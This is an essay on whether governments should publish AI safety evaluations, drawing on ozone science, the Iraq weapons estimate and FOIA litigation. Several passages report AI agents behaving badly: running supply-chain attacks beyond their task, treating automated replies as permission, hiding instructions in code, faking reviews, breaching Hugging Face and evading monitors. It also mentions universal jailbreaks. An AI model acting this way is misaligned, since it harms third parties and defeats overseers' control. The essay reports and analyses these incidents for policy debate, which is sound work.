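AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test itself in more detail and states that evaluators did not deliberately plant any way into the Zero Energy network. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and they drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating systems. A company can use these facts to estimate what an attack might cost, but nobody could repeat the attack from them.

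UK AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router. This let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they reached protected systems more easily than the evaluators had intended. Because the mistake is public, readers can allow for it when they judge the result. If an agency made the same mistake in a classified test, only a few people with security clearance could notice it.

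These reports are good evidence against classifying success rates. Britain is a close US ally with many of the same adversaries, and its government decided it could publish the reports. They do not show that publication is risk-free, since it would be very hard to find out whether a criminal had chosen Astra after reading about its performance. They also provide little evidence about whether UK AISI could safely release its complete logs.

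### Why the ozone panels had less to hide

Knowing how CFCs destroy ozone gave nobody a weapon. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and spread around the globe on the way, so an attacker would suffer too. That makes them useless for opening a hole in the ozone layer over an enemy, an idea the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald speculated about in *How to Wreck the Environment* (1968). Companies already knew how to make CFCs, and Molina and Rowland's findings did not help anyone release more of them. Almost all the security benefit of publishing the findings went to people trying to prevent the damage.

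The ozone layer also does not behave differently when scientists measure it, so the panels did not have to worry about leaked tests. Of the five arguments for secrecy, only company confidentiality mattered much, and it led the parties to protect some production figures. There was perhaps one small risk of misuse, because a company making CFCs illegally could look up the gaps in the monitoring network and build its factory there.

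The ozone panels' success is weak evidence that governments could safely publish everything they learn about AI, because the panels never had to decide whether to publish a working attack on a power grid or instructions for making a pathogen.

### Loss of control, failed safeguards and jobs

Much of the evidence about AI risk is of little use to an attacker. Evidence about loss of control, for example, concerns what models do against or beyond their instructions. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulations in which models could carry out a supply-chain attack, that is, slip malicious code into software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none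 for GPT-5.5.

Astra often asked for permission first, and it sometimes took an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval. Companies that use AI agents can act on this finding by changing their automated replies, but criminals gain almost nothing from it. The main uncertainty is whether Astra behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

Transcripts of agents' actions are more sensitive, since they may contain attack techniques or identify victims. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example from the full report, in which one agent submitted code to a software project with instructions hidden in it, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. An attacker could copy this trick, but the people who maintain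 such projects need to know about it to recognise it.

If a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors gets into training data, later models might imitate the evasion. This gives evaluators another reason to withhold some of the method and evidence, but they can still publish how often the monitors failed.

Evidence about failed safeguards is more like evidence about software flaws. A jailbreak is a way to make a model ignore its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of request. Anyone can copy a working example, so it is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness. The developer can fix it for every user at once if the model runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

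In December 2025 the British government published findings about jailbreaks without including the jailbreaks. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

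Evidence about AI's effects on jobs most resembles ozone evidence. The same month, UK AISI described a pilot study, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models increase workers' productivity on common tasks. The results have no obvious use for hackers or hostile armies. Researchers do have to protect employees' personal records and companies' staffing plans, but statistical agencies have long protected both by publishing totals.

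## Shared estimates of risk

UK AISI publishes AI models' scores on hacking tests and explains how it ran the tests, so officials in any country can use the results in their own estimates of the danger. If the NSA measures the same abilities and classifies the results, foreign officials know only what American officials choose to tell them. A published estimate can still be wrong, but people outside the original group can find errors, add their own evidence and learn why experts disagree. Governments that began with different views of a risk can then move closer to a shared estimate.

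### Errors, pooled evidence and reasons for disagreement

Errors are hard to find when only the conclusion is public. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1 per cent a year. Politicians in several countries cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Other economists struggled to reproduce the figure until 2013, when Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff and found that a formula had left out five countries. He and two colleagues recalculated average growth as 2.2 per cent a year.

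The faulty formula explained only a small part of the difference. The rest came mainly from how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries and which years they included, and they defended those choices. Once both sides were working from the same file, readers could separate the mistake from the disagreements over judgement.

Pooling evidence also depends on knowing where it came from. Suppose laboratories in two countries both report that a model can break into a water company's systems. The second result adds a lot if the laboratories wrote separate tests, but very little if they used the same simulated network with the same fault in it, because it repeats the first one's mistake. Readers can tell which happened if the laboratories publish their methods. Two governments that exchange only conclusions may count one piece of evidence twice.

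Experts may also agree about a test but disagree about the risk. One may expect hospitals to repair their software within days, and another within months. A minister who hears only that the experts put the chance of a disaster at 2 per cent and 20 per cent might order more tests of the model, when a survey of hospitals would be more useful. The common scenarios in the 1985 ozone assessment helped negotiators separate such sources of disagreement.

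### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real model. A government tester and an outsider both start by putting the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent. The tester then gets a test result that is nine times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

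new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A probability of 10 per cent equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 1 to 1, so the tester now puts the chance at 50 per cent.

The outsider hears only that the government has issued a warning. He thinks the probability of a warning is 0.9 if the danger is real, but still 0.6 if it is not, perhaps because officials are cautious or want a larger budget. A warning is therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real. Hearing it raises his odds that the danger is real from 1:9 to 1:6, or from a probability of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

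Neither of them has made a mistake. The tester may think the outsider complacent, and the outsider may think the tester alarmist, though they would agree if they had both seen the result. Listeners who trust the government to different degrees will also disagree with each other:

| Who | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
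| Close ally | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| The outsider | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Rival who thinks the government would warn anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Tester, who saw the result | – | – | 50% |

If the government publishes the test, everyone in the table can use the result itself, and whether officials exaggerate matters much less. The others' estimates may still not rise to 50 per cent. A specialist abroad might notice that the test was too easy, so that a harmless model would have produced the same result half as often as a dangerous one. Everyone, including the tester, should then settle on an estimate of about 18 per cent.

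The outsider can also learn from the absence of a warning. If the government in this example always publishes its warnings, he should lower his estimate to about 3 per cent when none appears. But if it never publishes results of either kind, he learns nothing from its silence and should stay at 10 per cent. The June 2026 order does not require anyone to publish results, so the lack of an NSA announcement about a model is little reassurance.

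Real governments seldom start from the same estimate, and nobody can say with confidence that a result is exactly nine times more likely if a model is dangerous than if it is not. Publication doesn't remove these difficulties, but it gives people a specific number or assumption to argue about.

### Claims about Mythos and classified US systems

In June 2026 the public was in the outsider's position. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the Associated Press, he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

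The Economist quoted Warner three days later. About a week after that, the quotation spread widely on social media, where some users wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which testers attacked their own side's networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that taking the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

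On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reported that the White House and the Defense Department had not immediately responded to its questions.

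| Question | Senator Warner | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| What did Mythos do? | "Broke into" systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| How many systems? | "Almost all" classified systems | Not stated |
| How quickly? | Within hours | Within hours for finding flaws; no time given for exploiting them |
| Who took part? | Not stated | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies |

Both accounts could be accurate if the testers used Mythos to find the flaws and then exploited them by other means. Warner may also have condensed what Rudd told him, perhaps because he was arguing for compulsory testing of new models. Or the official may have played down an embarrassing result to reassure people about the security of classified networks.

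To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know several things about the test:

- how many systems the testers attacked, since "almost all" could mean four out of five or hundreds
- whether Mythos started outside the networks or already had access to them
- what counted as breaking in
- how much help it had from people and other tools
- how long the same testers would have taken without it

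The last of these matters most for estimating the risk from AI. If the networks were so poorly defended that a skilled team could have entered them in a day without Mythos, the test is stronger evidence of the networks' weakness than of Mythos's abilities.

Because the record of the test was unavailable, guesses about it were reported as facts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented Joshi's guess about other tools and special conditions as a description of what had happened. It also dated the test to 11 June, which was the date of the hearing, and suggested that the test explained an order the government issued the next day.

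That order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic couldn't readily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company said that the government's letter gave no specific reason, and that officials had told it only verbally about a possible narrow way around Fable's safeguards. If the company's account is right, the order may have had little to do with the test on classified systems.

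Even the evidence about Fable reached very few people. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that Anthropic had given Katie Moussouris, a security executive, the research paper behind the order and asked for her assessment. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that the researchers had made only defensive requests of the model. Her account is useful, but it is one person's reading of a paper she received from the company with the most to gain from a favourable review.

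Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Reports put the number of signatories at anywhere from more than 30 to more than 100, probably because people kept adding their names. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the signatories described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that many signatories used other models for the same work. They asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for future risk assessments. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) adds that they wanted regulators to consult industry and academia, make rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

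The signatories worked with such models daily, but many of them wanted to keep using this one, and nothing suggests that they had seen the classified results. CAISI's later public scores give their claim some support, because GPT-5.5 beat the April version of Mythos on one of the two hacking benchmarks. But the scores don't cover Mythos 5 or show how any of these models would perform on a classified network.

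There is much better public evidence for the general claim that Mythos was good at hacking. The Next Web (2026) reports that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable than any model it had tested before. But the June order cut the British institute off from the newer models, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, and the administration had reportedly just told CAISI to pause its public reports. Two of the bodies best able to give other governments an independent comparison therefore could not readily provide one. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days without publishing the evidence that would have settled the argument.

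### The US estimate on Iraqi weapons in 2002

Outsiders can rarely compare a secret assessment with its public version. An exception is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a joint judgement by US intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on war. They issued an unclassified white paper on 4 October, three days after the classified text, and Congress authorised the use of force a week later.

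In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, which set the two texts side by side. It found that the agencies had removed caveats and weakened or hidden disagreements:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Agencies admit that they have little specific information about the stockpile | No such admission |
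| Aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubt that Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagree; no agency named |
| Small unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence disputes that Iraq meant them mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents | No mention of the dispute |
| Biological weapons | No reference to the US homeland in the main judgement on delivery | A statement that Iraq could potentially use them against the US homeland |

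The missing names mattered in the case of the tubes because the doubters included the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges, who worked for the Energy Department. Their doubts deserved more weight than those of an ordinary minority, but a reader of the public paper could not know that the "some" included them. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

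The classified estimate was also badly wrong. The committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. The CIA had kept information about its sources from analysts at other agencies who might have questioned it. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and US analysts could not question. Investigators later searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

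Outsiders did find one of the errors before the war, once they had the evidence. In October 2002, US agencies received documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. They gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in February 2003. On 7 March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion still began less than two weeks later, so even a prompt correction may not sway leaders who have already decided what to do.

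The Iraq case is stronger evidence about public summaries than about secrecy as a whole. Publishing the full estimate in October 2002 would have exposed the weak evidence and the centrifuge experts' doubts, but most agencies agreed with its main conclusions. Several foreign intelligence services also suspected that Iraq still had some weapons, and UN inspectors had publicly listed materials that Iraq could not account for. The case is also subject to selection bias, because people hear much less about secret estimates that turned out to be right than about this one, which failed so badly that the Senate investigated it.

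### Mistakes and consensus in public assessments

Public assessments also contain errors, and governments that rely on the same text may all repeat them. Publication allows outsiders to find these errors but does not guarantee that anyone will check. In 2007 the IPCC published a report stating that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. It had taken the date from a campaign group's report, although glaciologists thought that such large glaciers would last far longer. Anyone could have followed the reference, but the IPCC did not withdraw the claim until January 2010, nearly three years after publication.

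A mistake is harder to find when everyone makes it. Comparing the models in the 1985 ozone assessment could not have revealed the Antarctic hole, because none of them had predicted it.

Experts who want to agree may also leave out the possibilities they disagree about. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it thought scientists understood this too poorly to estimate. The IPCC said so openly, but many readers remembered only the range. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued that the pursuit of agreement had led assessors to understate the chance of a much worse outcome.

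An open panel can show the public less disagreement than exists among its members, much as the white paper on Iraq did. The remedy in both cases is to publish the disagreement along with the conclusion. But readers can check an open panel's conclusions against the studies it cites, which they couldn't do with the white paper.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried to create something like the ozone assessments for AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they agreed to support an international review of the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of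 its advisory panel. The British government provides the secretariat, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on new risks from the most capable ones. It leaves out much military AI, such as weapons that depend on narrower systems. It summarises the evidence without recommending particular policies.

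The report relies mainly on published research and on what developers disclose, and it acknowledges weaknesses in both. According to the report, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, models have become better at distinguishing a test from real work, and developers have reasons to withhold important information. The report also describes a wide range of expert opinion about how likely loss of control is, so governments can at least see that the question is open.

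The AI report has nothing comparable to the ozone panels' chlorine tables, because nobody can reliably calculate how much harm would follow from, say, delaying every frontier model by 30 days. Governments can use the report to agree on what the evidence is, but they would find it hard to base the timing of a restriction on it.

It also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview two months after the 2026 edition appeared. The writers published two shorter updates between the first and second editions. Such updates help, but they can't include new evidence until someone discloses it.

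According to TIME, the United States backed the first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition. China, Britain and other governments did support it. The lack of American support doesn't weaken the report's evidence, but it leaves the country with most of the leading developers free to ignore the report.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

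The Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain. This boundary is hard to draw for hacking, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can probably find them in a defence ministry's. The Panel may assess the model's general ability, but a classified test on military networks would seem to fall outside its mandate, even if the United States were willing to share the results.

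The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report on 1 July and described it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. That claim is slightly overstated, since the International AI Safety Report had already appeared twice, but the Panel has a wider remit, with seven subjects that include the economy, human rights, culture, child safety and security. The Panel's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

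The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its findings to governments in Geneva that month, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on international negotiations. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* is available in English and French, with a summary in all six official UN languages. The next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, governments at the Dialogue have no binding controls to tighten after reading a report.

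The Panel and the International AI Safety Report agree on much, including the dilemma about timing. But Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much the same published research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working separately from different data.

A week after the Panel's first report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned its independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the Panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much they gave or on what conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers found no evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that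 recommended creating such a panel.

The critics also objected to how the report handled disagreement. The Panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. A government could not tell from this whether two members or twenty doubted a finding. The critics asked the Panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each, and to use standard terms for its confidence in a finding.

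They also objected that the Panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models but bases many of its claims about capabilities on those tests. The Panel could explain better how it allows for bias in them. But an open panel can only use published evidence, and developers' own results make up a larger share of that evidence when government testers keep theirs secret.

The critics were also unsure whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. The Panel replied in September that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings and that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not prove that anyone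 had changed a finding, but they would be easier to judge if members published their interests and stood aside where necessary. The ozone technology panel already requires its members to declare their interests every year.

### The Panel's brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, dealt with a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach in July, and Fortune reported that OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations on 26 August. The Panel, whose 40 members come from every region of the world, has no power to demand a company's records, so it could hardly have assessed the incident without these disclosures. It released the brief less than four weeks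 after the investigations came out, before final editing, so that leaders would have it at that week's General Assembly.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that three conditions for it had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed the agents to do so. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

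The Panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. Some readers may think it drew too broad a conclusion about training from one incident, though it also considered other research. They can consult the investigations and dispute the conclusion.

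Like the Panel's first report, the brief is weakened by its reliance on a developer for much of its evidence. The outside investigators had to rely on OpenAI for access to its records, so the Panel probably missed anything the company left out. Even so, any government could read both the assessment and the investigations behind it. For the test of Mythos on classified US systems, most governments had only one sentence from a senator and a correction from an unnamed official.

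## Public scrutiny

Americans had little more than that to go on either, although their own government had helped to run the test. Public scrutiny of a risk assessment means that people outside the body that made it can check the work and act on what they find. Legislators, courts, journalists and outside scientists need to be able to do four things:

- learn the rule that officials apply
- check how officials applied it in a particular case
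- contest the finding with evidence of their own
- hold someone responsible for a mistake or an abuse

### Open hearings on ozone

In June 1986 a Senate subcommittee chaired by John Chafee, a Republican, held two days of open hearings on ozone and climate. The witnesses included Sherwood Rowland and Robert Watson, who had led the 1985 international assessment. Senators or CFC manufacturers who doubted Watson's account could look up the assessment or ask another chemist to read it. The printed record, *Ozone Depletion, the Greenhouse Effect, and Climate Change* (1986), contains the testimony.

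In October 1987, senators held a hearing on the flights over Antarctica. The aircraft had returned only a few weeks earlier, so the results were still preliminary, and some had not been published in a journal. But other scientists heard the claims at the same time as the senators and could object to them.

Public statements also let senators hold a company to its word. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, Du Pont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Three senators reminded the company of the promise in February 1988. Because Du Pont's refusal in early March was also public, it was awkward to defend once the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings.

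### What legislators can do after a closed briefing

The Senate held its first classified briefing on AI for all senators in July 2023, with speakers from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That September Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began a series of private forums where senators met technology executives, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The briefing and the forums both excluded the public, but they had very different rules about what participants could say afterwards.

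Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but their aides do. After a classified briefing, a member may use the information to decide how to vote, discuss it with colleagues who are allowed to hear it, question the agency in another closed session, or send the agency a classified letter. The member may not share it with voters, reporters, uncleared aides or outside scientists. The ban on consulting outsiders is especially limiting on technical subjects. A senator who hears that a model found flaws in a network within hours may not know whether that is impressive, and cannot ask an independent security researcher.

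The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But each chamber can punish its own members, including by expelling them. The intelligence committees can also vote to release classified information, and can take the matter to the full chamber if the president objects. The House committee voted in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance, but President Trump supported its release.

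Senator Ron Wyden's experience shows how little one member of Congress can do about a secret program. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it in public. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

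In 2021 Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of national intelligence and the CIA. According to the Justice Department's (2025) summary of a later lawsuit over records, the CIA released the letter with redactions, and the national intelligence office was still withholding parts of it when the case came to court.

A legislator can usually describe a private but unclassified briefing to reporters or check it with an expert, unless another law protects the information. Members who keep quiet mostly do so out of courtesy or because they want to be invited again. After the first forum in 2023, Schumer told reporters that everyone there had agreed that government should have a role in regulating AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that technology billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors. The public could hear both accounts but had no transcript to check them against.

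### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

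In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy sought the full text of the voluntary framework for testing AI models, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority for the framework. It also requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government had announced in July to help AI companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. It did not ask for the NSA's benchmark, so even if the government released everything requested, the threshold for a covered frontier model would probably remain secret.

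Agencies have ten days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the deadline, and the science office asked the group to resend its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month. The normal deadline for a full answer had not yet passed, so the group had to show that waiting would do harm. It argued that new models were already going through the secret review, that California was setting its own AI standards without having seen the federal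 ones, and that a law GOLD EAGLE depended on was about to expire. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists California state senator Josh Becker among those who filed supporting declarations.

Reporters had meanwhile learned some of the framework's contents from people who attended White House briefings. According to one account, which Protect Democracy cited to the court, the framework excludes open-source models and restricts the developer's employees from using a covered model during the government's review. Such leaks help, but a reader can't tell whether the source remembered the text correctly or left something out.

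The first records arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that they ran to 132 pages, nearly all redacted. He learned little except that the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE as given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four bodies, withheld everything it had found, which came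 to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index that came with it:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

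Exemption 1 protects classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers certain internal advice, and the government claimed it for presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice.

Outsiders can learn a few things from the index alone. Officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the first access decisions cannot have followed the final rules. The only record it lists on legal authority is a draft order from nine days before the president signed the final version. It lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may never have written down any terms for companies, or their search may have missed them.

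Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November, and there seem to be no reports of one since.

### From "unclassified" to national security

Axios reported on 3 August that the framework was finished. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy relied on this remark in court and pointed out that the June order classifies only the benchmarking process. By the end of October the government was withholding the framework, partly on the grounds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause grave damage to national security.

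The two positions may not conflict. The official may have spoken imprecisely. Only part of the document may be classified, such as a sentence describing the threshold. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but it claims that no part can reasonably be separated. The government may also have classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to classify a record that someone has already requested, as long as they have not officially released it, but a very senior official must direct this for each document.

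The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above the one hearing this case, restated that exemption 1 covers information that meets the order's criteria and has been properly classified. So the judge will probably want to know who classified the framework, and when. An anonymous remark to a reporter is unlikely to decide the case, because courts usually treat information as public only after an official, documented disclosure.

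Sharing some of this material with companies has created another difficulty for the government. Three developers reviewed a draft of the framework, and the 28 messages went to AI laboratories. If the messages were classified, the recipients needed clearances and secure systems to read them. Some laboratories have both, but the government would have to explain how it sent the messages.

The other exemptions vary in strength. The names of trusted partners are probably the hardest records to obtain, because the government took them from confidential customer lists and the Supreme Court made exemption 4 easier to use in 2019. The 2015 act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. That description fits the framework poorly, because the government wrote the framework itself.

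Privilege for presidential communications may be a bigger obstacle. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than others. In a lawsuit over a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge this autumn rejected the government's claims of privilege for legal advice and deliberations but was still considering its claim of presidential privilege. Protect Democracy can cite a 2013 ruling in which a judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive was final, unclassified and widely distributed within the government, and the judge was unwilling to let officials govern by what amounted to secret law. That ruling will be of limited help if the framework was properly classified.

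### Requests from Congress and civil society

Politicians and campaigners who want more published don't all want the same things. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director after press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. In the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help American researchers and developers compete. He also valued CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

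Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to complain that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research this subject and publish its findings as appropriate. Khanna also asked Lutnick to explain why CAISI had lost two directors in a few months, why it had removed documents about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports.

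Lutnick could satisfy much of both letters by publishing more about Chinese models. That would help a company choosing between them, but voters would still not know what the government had learned about American ones. Officials could also publish their rivals' weaknesses while withholding those of domestic companies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House for the framework itself. Tim Harper of the centre told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This argument supports publishing a rule more strongly than publishing a test result, because an explanation of the president's legal authority seems hard to use as a weapon.

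### Favouritism and error

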